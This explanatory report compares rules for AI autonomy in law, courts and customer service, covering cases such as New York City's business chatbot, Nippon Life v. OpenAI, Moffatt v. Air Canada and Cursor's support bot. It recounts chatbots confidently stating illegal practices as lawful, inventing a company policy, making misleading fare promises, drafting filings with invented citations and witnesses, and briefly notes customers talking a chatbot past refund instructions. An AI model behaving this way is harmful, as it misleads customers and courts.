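New York City's chatbot for business owners, launched in autumn 2023, also gave information, and much of it was wrong. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes tests that its reporters and another newsroom, THE CITY, carried out in 2024. According to the chatbot's answers, employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash, all of which were illegal.

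Greacen would let a clerk answer the question "Can I keep part of the tips?" But Greacen also told clerks who were unsure of an answer to pass the question to a supervisor instead. The chatbot gave its wrong answers confidently and had no supervisor to ask.

In response, the city improved some answers, apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take, and added a disclaimer telling users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. The disclaimer put the chatbot more firmly in the permitted category but did not correct its answers. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the chatbot appeared unable to provide accurate or consistent information. In January 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and announced plans to remove it to save money. The city had taken it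 down by 4 February.

### When a chatbot acts like a lawyer

Washington Courts' *What kind of legal help may court staff provide to the public?* gives two reasons for restricting what staff may say. Staff must stay neutral, and they must not engage in the unauthorised practice of law (doing legal work for others without a licence). Only the second reason applies to a company's chatbot, because it has no duty to be neutral between the sides in a case.

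People may represent themselves in court without a law licence, and many now use chatbots to help them do it. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two recent studies that flagged AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people representing themselves. The article examines one of the first lawsuits over whether the company behind a chatbot is practising law.

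Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI hit with lawsuit claiming ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed lawyer* reports that the insurer Nippon Life is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages from OpenAI. Nippon alleges that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and asked her lawyer a year later about reopening it. The lawyer reminded her that she had signed a release ruling this out. She then uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit", and its answer was yes. She dismissed her lawyers and, according to Nippon, filed more than 60 documents written by ChatGPT in two lawsuits, including one document with an invented citation.

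If these allegations are right, this was leakage by drift. Asking whether a court can reopen a settled case would have been a request for information. Judging whether Dela Torre's own lawyer had misled her was much closer to advice, and drafting her filings went even further.

Kalish thinks an unlicensed friend who had done the same would clearly have broken the law. How the law applies to a company is less clear. A 1917 Illinois statute bans corporations from providing legal services, but Nippon sued under an older one written for unlicensed individuals. A ruling for OpenAI might therefore leave the main question open.

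OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case, arguing that the people who misuse ChatGPT are responsible for the filings, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). It also argues that ChatGPT improves access to justice but cannot have the knowledge or intent needed to help someone abuse the courts. Nippon replies that OpenAI is responsible for its tool and supplied the intent through the way it trained the model. Kalish accuses OpenAI of making incompatible arguments about ChatGPT's benefits and its lack of intent. They are more compatible than Kalish suggests, because a book of legal forms also helps people without having any intent. But unlike ChatGPT, a book of forms can't tell a particular reader that her lawyer was wrong. The case was still pending in early October.

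Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* blames the product's design, because OpenAI didn't make the chatbot refuse to move from legal information to legal practice. Such a refusal would be a communication-based rule written into the software. It might have stopped Dela Torre, but it would also stop people with good claims who can't afford a lawyer. As a milder safeguard, when someone mentions a signed release or a lawyer's warning, the chatbot could explain the risks of going ahead and urge them to get a second lawyer's opinion first.

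In March, New York legislators were considering a narrower bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue, according to Legal.io's *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. The bill would be fairly easy to enforce, but it wouldn't stop a chatbot that never claimed to be a lawyer from drafting 60 filings.

### Garfield AI and small debts

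England took a different approach to direct contact. In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) for England and Wales authorised Garfield AI, a law firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. According to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*, the client uploads invoices and contracts, and the software drafts documents, handles correspondence and guides the client through each step of the claim.

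The SRA allowed this on several conditions:

- The software takes a step only when the client has approved it.
- It can't propose relevant case law, which the SRA considers a high-risk area for language models.
- The firm supervises and monitors the system, with closer oversight of claims in the initial launch phase.
- Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

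Garfield also says that it doesn't advise on the merits of a case, according to Legal Era's *SRA authorises first law firm providing legal services*. This limit follows the traditional distinction between information and advice. The other conditions are mostly based on the consequences of errors. The firm handles small sums, the regulator has excluded the task in which errors seemed most likely, and because a debt claim is only about money, insurance can repay a client.

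The client's approval gives limited protection against legal errors, because human review requires a qualified person and a freelancer who is owed money usually isn't one. They can tell whether the software has copied the invoice correctly, but probably not whether it has chosen the right legal claim. Their approval mainly ensures that nobody sues a customer without the freelancer's consent. The solicitors have to catch the legal errors, and how well they do so depends on how many claims they check after the launch phase.

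Garfield reported its first court victory in June 2026, after helping a freelance human resources provider recover about £7,000 from a hospitality business. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *First litigation win for AI law firm* (2026), the software prepared the claim and was used to challenge a counter-claim, and the firm hired a barrister shortly before the trial. The case shows that the stakes of a small claim can grow, since a counter-claim may put the client's own money at risk, but one win is too few to tell how often the system makes mistakes. In Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, Garfield's founder predicted that clients would want human lawyers for higher-value cases.

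### Courts' rules for their own AI

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. It treats similar tools in arbitration and other alternatives to court the same way. The Act's recitals exclude purely ancillary administrative work from this category, such as anonymising judgments or helping court staff communicate, if it does not affect the administration of justice in individual cases.

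That last condition makes the exception safer than a plain category for office work. Removing names from a finished judgment can't change who won, but summarising the evidence for a judge might, so software that does this would probably be high-risk. Scheduling is harder to classify because a tenant could lose their home while waiting for a hearing, even though setting dates sounds administrative.

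Other courts also separate judging from office work. California's Rule 10.430, adopted in 2025, requires any court that allows generative AI to have a policy covering its staff and any work judges do other than deciding cases. The policy must keep confidential information out of public AI systems and require users to take reasonable steps to verify the AI's output. Guidance for judges in England and Wales suggests that AI may be useful for summarising text and writing emails, but recommends against using it for legal research or analysis. A judge can check a summary against the original document, but would need to do further research to discover that a chatbot has missed an important case.

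These rules cover what happens inside a court. The EU's high-risk entry doesn't include research tools that lawyers use for their own clients, even though judges rely on what lawyers file.

### How invented material reaches a court

Errors in summarising a trial transcript can end up in a court filing, even though the task looks like ordinary office work. Stephen Aarons, a lawyer in New Mexico, gave ChatGPT a transcript and other materials from a murder trial, expecting "a bulletproof summary". The main brief in his client's appeal then contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist, according to *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. In September 2026, the state's Supreme Court fined Aarons $5,000, held him in contempt and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board. A public defender has taken over the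 appeal. ChatGPT's output affected the case of a client serving a life sentence without the client having to communicate with it.

Invented case citations are much more common. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A separate British count reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

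The number of cases seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. Part of the fall may disappear as he finds older decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 cases at the end of December 2025. Subtracting this year's cases from the current total leaves 944 from before 2026, so he probably found more than 200 of them later. The database also can't include inventions that no judge noticed.

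Judges have imposed a wide range of penalties on lawyers:

- A federal judge in New York ended a case against the side whose lawyer had filed false citations. The judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.
- A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs, as Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports.
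- Alabama's Supreme Court made a lawyer pay $17,200, restricted the lawyer's future filings and referred the matter to the state bar.
- Georgia's Supreme Court suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

Charlotin's database lists both the trial judge and the prosecutor in the Georgia case as having used AI. The Supreme Court threw out the trial court's order and sent the case back. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

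People who represent themselves usually get only a warning, judging by the database's entries from spring 2026. But an Iowa appeals court refused to consider one such person's arguments because no valid authority supported them.

Lawyers can't avoid the problem just by choosing specialist software. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that most of the errors came from general chatbots, but Charlotin's database also lists products from LexisNexis and a legal assistant called CoCounsel. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. Those tests used older versions of the tools, so the current rate may well be lower.

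### What lawyers have to check

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, explains how its model rules of professional conduct apply to generative AI. It isn't binding, because each state sets its own rules, but it covers most of what a law firm's policy would need:

- Competence: lawyers must understand what a tool can and can't do, and check its output to a degree that suits the tool and the task.
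- Confidentiality: they need a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from what users type. Standard wording in a contract isn't enough.
- Communication: they must tell the client when AI will influence a significant decision in the case.
- Honesty to the court: they must check citations and arguments before filing and correct any false statement.
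- Supervision: senior lawyers must set policies on AI and train staff to follow them.
- Fees: lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for time they actually spent.

How much a lawyer must check depends mostly on the consequences of a mistake. The opinion says that a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts, and found its summaries accurate, may not need to reread every contract in a large set. Checking only a sample is sensible if a few mistakes would do little harm, but it would be a poor way to check a brief, where one invented witness can discredit an appeal.

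Courts are adding more specific duties. One state has changed its rules so that filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. The two parts of this requirement take very different amounts of work. Hicks, writing for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records, matches each kind of mistake with whatever can catch it:

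| Mistake | What can catch it |
|---|---|
| A case that doesn't exist | A free citation look-up |
| A real case that doesn't support the point | A careful reading of the case |
| A real case that a court has since overturned | A citator, which tracks how later decisions treated a case |
| A needless concession, or a strong argument left out | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Checking that a case exists takes seconds, so a firm has no good excuse for citing one that doesn't. The last mistake in the table, conceding a point the client needed, may do more damage because it can occur in a brief that reads well and cites only real cases. Hicks cites recent tests in which even the strongest models sometimes made this mistake. A rule focused on invented citations would not catch it.

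Whoever signs the brief also needs time to read it. In November, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief that cited invented authorities. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge sanctioned only two of them. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. A firm could reduce this risk by requiring the draft to reach the signing lawyer at least two days before the filing deadline, with a copy of every case it cites.

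## Customer service: answering, promising and changing accounts

Clinics and courts restrict direct contact between AI and the public, but in customer service it is routine. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), most businesses now rely on chatbots as their main way of dealing with customers' concerns. These chatbots do three kinds of work:

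- Answering: the chatbot explains something, such as how to reset a router or when a parcel should arrive.
- Promising: it states what the company will do, for example that a customer can return a coat within 90 days for a full refund.
- Acting: it changes something on the customer's account by issuing a refund, cancelling a contract or moving a flight.

A communication-based scheme treats answers, promises and account changes alike as direct contact, although the consequences of an error differ greatly. A customer who gets the wrong delivery date usually finds out within days and loses little. A wrong promise can lead someone to spend money they would otherwise have kept, and the company may have to repay it. A wrong account change takes effect at once. If an airline cancels the wrong booking and resells the seat, it may not be able to give the seat back.

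An answer can be more dangerous than an action, though. Telling someone who smells gas to wait a week for an engineer could do far more harm than refunding $5 to the wrong person.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The difference between an answer and a promise is easy to miss. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, a chatbot seemed only to be explaining a policy. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's date. But its answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept requests after the trip.

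Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee estimated the reduced fare at about 380 Canadian dollars each way. There is no evidence that they discussed applying for it afterwards. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction on 17 November. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link to the correct page.

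Moffatt then took the case to the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure, that the correct information was elsewhere on its website, and that its contract terms protected it. It also argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, thought this last argument implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is his, although people often attribute it to the airline.

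Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation and found that Moffatt had proved all five required elements: the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement carelessly, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and Moffatt lost money as a result. Rivers reasoned that a chatbot is part of a company's website, and that the company is responsible for everything on the site. Customers have no reason to know that one part is accurate and another is not, and they should not have to check one against the other. The contract defence failed because Air Canada never supplied the relevant terms.

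In February 2024, the tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (The fares and taxes listed in the decision actually give damages of $670.88. The tribunal made two $10 mistakes in its arithmetic, both in the airline's favour.)

A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used generative AI. But the decision's reasoning would apply to any technology, and it suggests that linking to the correct policy gives a company little protection if its chatbot contradicts that policy. A company could reduce the risk by letting the software generate explanations but requiring it to quote promises exactly from approved text.

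A chatbot may give the same wrong answer about a fare to everyone who asks. If a thousand customers had relied on that answer as Moffatt did, the airline would have owed about $650,000. Someone rating this task beforehand would probably have called it low-risk, because a wrong answer costs one customer a few hundred dollars.

### A policy that didn't exist

In April 2025, the support bot for Cursor, an AI code editor, invented a policy. Some users had found that switching computers logged them out. When one of them asked why, the bot, which used the name Sam, replied that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. Users shared the reply online, and some announced that they were cancelling. Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, apologised publicly and said that the company would label AI replies to support emails.

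Air Canada's chatbot promised a refund that the airline's policy did not allow, while Cursor's invented a restriction. A company will probably hear from a customer who is denied a promised refund, but a customer who believes an invented restriction may accept it or leave without complaining. Cursor found out quickly because its users discussed the restriction in public. A company that checks only complaints will miss many of the mistakes that favour it, so it should also read a sample of conversations in which the bot refused something.

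Neither bot changed anyone's account. A rule that restricted only actions would have allowed both replies.

### Duties to disclose AI and offer a person

Sam's name and manner gave customers little reason to suspect they were writing to software. Several governments now require companies to disclose that a chatbot is not human, to let customers reach a person, or both. The table draws on BOE's *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (2025), the text in Spain's official gazette; GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) for California; and congress.wiki's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* for a US federal bill.

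| Rule | Must the company disclose AI? | How soon can customers reach a person? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's Law 10/2025 | No separate duty for bots, but human operators must identify themselves | On average, within three minutes for 95% of requests | In force, with time to adapt until 28 December |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, unless it is obvious | No right to a person | Start date of 2 August 2026 |
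| California's AB 1609 | Yes, if a reasonable person would probably be misled | Within 15 minutes, or at a set time within one business day | Signed on 28 September; should take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act | Yes | Immediate transfer to someone in the US | Proposed |

Spain's law covers basic services, such as energy, water, post and passenger transport, and large companies that sell to consumers. They may use chatbots, but not as the only way to get help, and customers must be able to ask for a person at any point in the conversation. A customer who is unhappy with the operator can ask for a supervisor. Companies may not end a call because the customer has waited too long. The year companies were given to prepare ends on 28 December (Salvador, 2026, *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención*).

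EU law gives customers no such right across all industries. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* explains that companies using a chatbot must also offer traditional contact channels, such as a postal address and a phone number, but this does not guarantee that a person will answer the phone. The series said that the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law then still planned, might create the right. The European Commission proposed the Act on 11 November 2026, with nearly twenty new obligations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, so the Act gives customers no new rights for now.

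California's AB 1609 applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A 2018 state law already prohibited using bots to deceive customers into buying something, but only if the company intended to mislead them. AB 1609 requires disclosure regardless of intent. To meet its time limits, a company only has to make a "good faith effort", which it can do by following commercially reasonable standards. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

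The law exempts hospitals for almost all communications about care, including scheduling, referrals, billing and prior authorisation. Someone dealing with a hospital's chatbot therefore cannot insist on a person, even though someone with a faulty television can. A law based on consequences would be very unlikely to include that exemption.

Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in 2025 to protect jobs as well as customers. Employers would have to give 120 days' notice before moving call centre work abroad, according to the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section* (2025) from Gallego's office. A broader chatbot bill would also require disclosure and let customers request a human operator, according to the privacy group EPIC. Congress has not passed either bill. Under President Biden, the government promised a rule that would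 let people reach a human by pressing a single button, but regulators never wrote it, according to *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*.

### The case for and against fixed waiting times

Supporters of AB 1609 rely partly on surveys. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) quotes one in which 81% of 594 consumers would rather wait at least a minute for a person than use an AI assistant immediately. Only 16% of that group, or about 13% of everyone surveyed, would wait eleven minutes or longer. California's 15-minute limit is therefore longer than most of them would wait, and Spain's three-minute limit is closer to what they want.

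Shorter limits cost more because companies need enough staff to meet them during their busiest hours. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised an earlier version of the bill, which required a person within five minutes, as too rigid. InternetWorks, an industry group, objected that the bill treated very different services alike. The final law partly addresses these objections by allowing 15 minutes or an appointment and exempting services with a free version.

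InternetWorks has a point about the remaining companies. The law sets the same waiting time for a customer who has forgotten a password as for one whose bank account a thief has emptied. A company could comply and still serve the second customer badly, so it would do better to handle urgent problems first.

### What a severity score leaves out

An energy company might rate its meter-reading chatbot as low-risk because staff can easily correct a wrong reading. But a customer whose speech the software can't recognize may be unable to submit a reading at all. The company would not count this as an error, so a severity score would not include it, just as it would not include the unequal waits at overbooked clinics.

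Spain's law requires companies to take account of the digital skills of older and disabled customers, and to give both groups priority on the phone. Deaf customers can choose text messaging or sign-language video interpretation instead of a voice call. These duties apply even when the customer's question is trivial.

Disclosure protects trust in a similar way. Like California's disclaimers on medical messages, it helps customers decide how far to rely on a reply and whether to ask for a second opinion, though it doesn't make the reply more accurate. A Cursor user who knew that Sam was a bot might have doubted the new policy. A company could also make money from a chatbot that never gives false information but keeps sending customers through the same steps until they abandon their claims. In the survey quoted by the Senate committee, 57% of respondents thought that companies adopted AI assistants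 mainly to save money or eliminate jobs.

A right to reach a person doesn't always solve the problem, because that person may have no power to help. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* calls for someone with the authority to make a decision. Spain partly meets this standard by letting customers ask for a supervisor. California requires only a human who provides customer service, so a company could comply with staff who just repeat the policy the chatbot gave.

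### Limits on refunds

A company that judges autonomy by consequences can limit what the software does to an account. Suppose an online shop uses these rules for refunds:

1. The software can refund up to $50 by itself, provided the order is real and the money returns to the original card.
2. For anything above $50, it prepares the request and a person approves it.
3. If automatic refunds to one customer would exceed $100 in 30 days, a person must approve the next one, however small.
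4. If automatic refunds across the whole shop reach $5,000 in a day, they stop until someone has found out why.

A customer who asks for $30 back gets it immediately, and one who asks for $80 waits for approval. A third customer wants $180 and splits the claim into four requests for $45. The cap on repeated refunds stops the software from paying all four. It pays the first two, a total of $90, and sends the third to a person because it would bring the total to $135.

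The daily limit protects the shop against many small refunds adding up to a large loss. If a trick for getting refunds spread online and a thousand customers each claimed $90, no refund would exceed the individual cap, but without the daily limit the shop would lose $90,000.

The shop can estimate a sensible limit by comparing the cost of review with the money it saves. If a review costs $2.50 in staff time and the software wrongly approves 5% of refunds, the shop loses an average of $2.50 to mistakes on each unreviewed $50 refund. Reviewing refunds under $50 therefore costs more than it saves, even if the reviewer catches every mistake. If reviewers catch only half the mistakes, the break-even amount rises to $100. The shop might still choose a lower limit to discourage fraud.

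The refund limit should be set in the payment system, where the chatbot can't exceed it. An instruction such as "never refund more than $50" is weaker because a persistent customer may persuade the chatbot to ignore it. The limit should also apply to what the chatbot promises. If it tells a customer that an $80 refund is on its way and a manager then refuses, the customer may have a claim like Moffatt's. For refunds above the limit, the chatbot should say only that it has sent the request for approval.

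Monetary limits mainly protect the company. They don't help a customer whose valid request the software rejects, so a refusal should come with an easy way to reach a person. They also don't cover actions that involve no money, such as changing the email address on an account. That change can let a thief take over the account, so the software should first confirm it through the old address or another trusted contact.

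Some actions, such as cutting off a phone line or electricity supply, need a person because the customer would suffer most from a mistake. Under Spanish law, a company generally may not suspend a continuing service, whether through software or a person, while it is handling a complaint about the reason for the suspension.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Whether an AI agent can handle even small refunds alone depends on how reliably it follows company policy. Steel.dev's *τ-bench* (2026) describes the best-known test of this. The agent talks to a simulated customer of a shop or an airline, looks up and changes records with software tools, and has to follow a policy manual. For example, a customer may want to cancel a ticket when the policy doesn't allow it.

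The AI company Sierra released τ-bench in 2024, when the leading models completed fewer than half of the tasks. By April 2026, the highest score Steel.dev had recorded was 88.2%, by Step-3.5-Flash. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* lists Claude Opus 4.6 first on the shop tasks of a successor, τ²-bench, with 91.9%, against an average of 75.2% for 23 models. Models released since these results may well score higher.

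These scores are for a typical attempt. τ-bench also has a stricter measure, pass^k, which counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all k attempts. An agent with a 91.9% success rate could have a pass^8 score from 51% to 92%. It would score 51% if every attempt at every task had the same chance of failing (0.919⁸ ≈ 0.51), and 92% if it always failed the same 8% of tasks and always completed the others.

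If the agent always fails at group bookings, the company can make a rule that sends those to a person and leaves the rest to the software. That kind of rule doesn't work if the agent fails at random, because the failures aren't confined to one type of task.

Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, from a university leaderboard for AI agents, reports repeated attempts at 26 airline tasks. The leading agent succeeded in 83.1% of attempts and scored 0.77 for consistency of outcome. The consistency scores match the share of tasks on which every attempt ended the same way, which would be 20 of the 26 for this agent. The second-place agent succeeded in 78.5% of attempts but was consistent on only 13 tasks, so it solved at most half of the tasks every time. A high consistency score doesn't mean an agent performs well. Another agent scored 0.69 but succeeded in only 32.1% of attempts, so its consistency came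 mostly from tasks it failed every time.

If the leading agent called a person whenever it was unsure, staff would still miss many of its mistakes, unless it asked for help so often that they also had to handle many requests it would have got right. It scored only 0.68 on a measure of how well its confidence separated successes from failures, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

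Princeton HAL found problems in 24 of the test's original 50 airline tasks, so it uses the other 26 for its main results. Some answer keys required agents to break the policy, for instance by cancelling flights that were not eligible for cancellation. Older scores on the full set may therefore understate how well agents follow rules.

τ-bench also grades mainly whether the agent leaves the company's records in the right state. An agent could make a false promise like the one in Moffatt's case and still pass, as long as it changed nothing it shouldn't have. A company needs its own test for promises, in which staff compare each one with the written policy and run every conversation several times. Ten correct runs out of ten would be encouraging, but too few to prove the agent reliable, like the 15 questions that Alaska's courts use to check their chatbot.

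## Comparing the two schemes on the same tasks

The cases from clinics, law and customer service involve different software under different laws, so they don't show directly how the two schemes would treat the same task. The table applies a simple version of each scheme to ten tasks. Under the communication-based scheme, software may do office work and record-keeping alone, but a person must approve anything that reaches a patient, client or customer, unless it only concerns logistics. Under the consequence-based scheme, software may work alone if an error would do little harm, but a person must approve each result if the harm would be of medium or high severity.

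| Task | Communication category | Severity of an error | Communication-based scheme | Consequence-based scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic: send appointment reminders | Office work | Low | Alone | Alone |
| Clinic: draft consultation notes | Record-keeping | Medium | Alone | With approval |
| Clinic: sort referral letters by urgency | Office work | High | Alone | With approval |
| Clinic: explain how to collect a urine sample | Direct contact | Low | With approval | Alone |
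| Clinic: answer a patient who reports a new symptom | Direct contact | High | With approval | With approval |
| Law office: enter court deadlines in the calendar | Office work | High | Alone | With approval |
| Law office: explain a legal term to a client | Direct contact | Low | With approval | Alone |
| Law office: advise a client whether to settle | Direct contact | High | With approval | With approval |
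| Service centre: explain how to reset a router | Direct contact | Low | With approval | Alone |
| Service centre: choose which unpaid accounts to disconnect | Office work | High | Alone | With approval |

The schemes disagree on seven of the ten tasks. The list over-represents borderline cases, so the result cannot be used to estimate how often they would disagree in a real organisation.

### Over-restriction and under-restriction

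A rule over-restricts when it blocks a harmless task or makes it wait for approval, and under-restricts when it lets software do a harmful task unchecked. If the severity ratings in the table are right, the communication-based scheme does both, because the type of communication is only a proxy for harm. It over-restricts the urine sample, legal term and router tasks, and under-restricts the notes, referral letter, court deadline and disconnection tasks.

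A wrong deadline in the law office's calendar can lose a client's case. The communication-based scheme gives the AI as much autonomy to enter that deadline as to book a meeting room, even though a paralegal could check the date against the court order in a minute. At the service centre, a payment credited to the wrong account could lead the software to cut off a household that has paid its electricity bill.

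Over-restriction does less damage each time but can happen far more often. If the service centre gets 1,000 questions a day about resetting routers and each answer takes two minutes to approve, the rule takes 33 hours of staff time a day while customers wait offline. Some of this checking may still be worthwhile. A client who asks what a legal term means may next ask what to do about it, and a lawyer who sees the conversation can step in before it turns into legal advice.

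The disagreement over notes is the easiest to settle within a communication-based scheme. Nevada's therapy law already keeps AI-generated session notes in the permitted category while requiring professionals to check them for accuracy.

The table is biased towards the consequence-based scheme, because it compares both schemes using severity ratings that only one of them uses. In practice, people will get some ratings wrong. They will probably restrict too little more often than too much, since raters can't account for harms they don't foresee and often want the system to go ahead. A cautious design such as TrustX's can have the opposite effect and put harmless tools in the top tier.

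A rule that restricted only direct contact with the public would not cover most of the systems in the Canadian government's first AI register. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems and found that about 86% were for government employees. Leaving these systems unrestricted would be reasonable for the many tools that search or summarise documents. But the register also includes a border agency tool that draws on 28 banks of personal data to flag high-risk travellers and goods, and the register contains almost nothing on how officers review the flags.

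Staff notice over-restriction every day because they have to approve messages that are nearly always fine, while under-restriction can stay hidden until somebody gets hurt. An organisation that adjusts its rule mainly in response to staff complaints will therefore tend to loosen it.

### Putting numbers on the harm

A clinic can compare two tasks by estimating the harm each is likely to do:

Expected harm = volume × error rate × share of errors not caught × severity

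Suppose the clinic's software sends 10,000 reminders a month and gets 1% of them wrong. Nobody checks the reminders, so the share of errors not caught is 1. A wrong reminder has a severity of 1. The software also sorts 400 referral letters and misjudges 2% of them. Staff catch half of these mistakes, and the clinic considers each remaining one 100 times as bad as a wrong reminder.

- Reminders: 10,000 × 0.01 × 1 × 1 = 100
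- Referral sorting: 400 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 400

Sorting referrals causes four times as much expected harm as sending reminders, even though the software sends 25 reminders for every referral it sorts. A communication-based scheme would let the software do both tasks on its own.

The result depends heavily on the severity weight of 100, which is a judgment rather than a measurement. Four misjudged letters get through each month, so the expected monthly harm is four times the weight the clinic chooses.

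| Severity of a misjudged letter | Expected harm from sorting | Compared with reminders |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | Less than half |
| 25 | 100 | Equal |
| 100 | 400 | 4 times |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 40 times |

Two sensible people could easily choose severities of 10 and 100 for an error in a letter, and they would rank the tasks in opposite orders. They might still agree on where to put the clinic's reviewers. Checking 10,000 reminders at 30 seconds each takes 83 hours and removes at most 100 units of harm, or about 1.2 an hour. Rereading 400 letters at five minutes each takes 33 hours. This removes up to 400 units at a severity of 100, or 12 an hour, and up to 40 units at a severity of 10, or about 1.2 an hour. Checking letters is therefore the better use of time at any severity above 10, even where reminders do more harm in total.

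The share of errors that reviewers miss is also easy to misjudge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people who oversee AI often trust it more than they should. If the clinic's reviewers missed two-thirds of the mistakes, as physicians did in Biro's simulation of patient messages, the expected harm from sorting would rise from 400 to about 533. A clinic can measure this share by planting errors, so the estimate is more reliable than the severity weight.

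### Why an average can hide a disaster

A severity of 100 might mean that every misjudged letter does about the same moderate harm, or that 99 out of 100 do no harm and the other one, with a severity of 10,000, leads to a death. The expected harm is 400 a month in both cases, but the clinic would experience them very differently.

In the case with rare deaths, 12 misjudged letters would get through in a three-month trial. If each has an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance that the trial passes without one is 0.99¹², or about 89%. The clinic would probably conclude that the errors were harmless. Over a full year, with 48 such letters, the chance of at least one disaster is about 38%.

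Errors may not be independent, either. An update could make the software misread every letter from one hospital, causing a year's worth of mistakes in a week. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) points out that many agents run on the same few language models, so a fault in one model can affect every agent built on it. A clinic should therefore estimate the harm from errors in the worst plausible week as well as in an average month.

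The formula leaves out the harm that approval itself causes through delays. Like a severity score, it also misses unequal waiting times.

### Healthcare skills with four separate labels

The ten tasks and their ratings are invented. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on real software. A skill is a folder of reusable instructions that tells an AI agent how to do a particular job. The public platform ClawHub listed 58,159 skills on 20 April 2026. One language model picked out the 557 that concerned healthcare, and another labelled each one's function, autonomy, general technical risk and effect on clinical decisions, among other things.

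If autonomy and clinical impact usually went together, a rule-writer could use one to predict the other. They mostly don't:

| Autonomy level | Skills | Skills that influence or drive clinical decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Passive tool | 38 | 2 (5%) |
| 2. Active assistant | 167 | 103 (62%) |
| 3. Delegated executor | 244 | 130 (53%) |
| 4. Supervised actor | 107 | 71 (66%) |
| 5. Autonomous agent | 1 | 1 |

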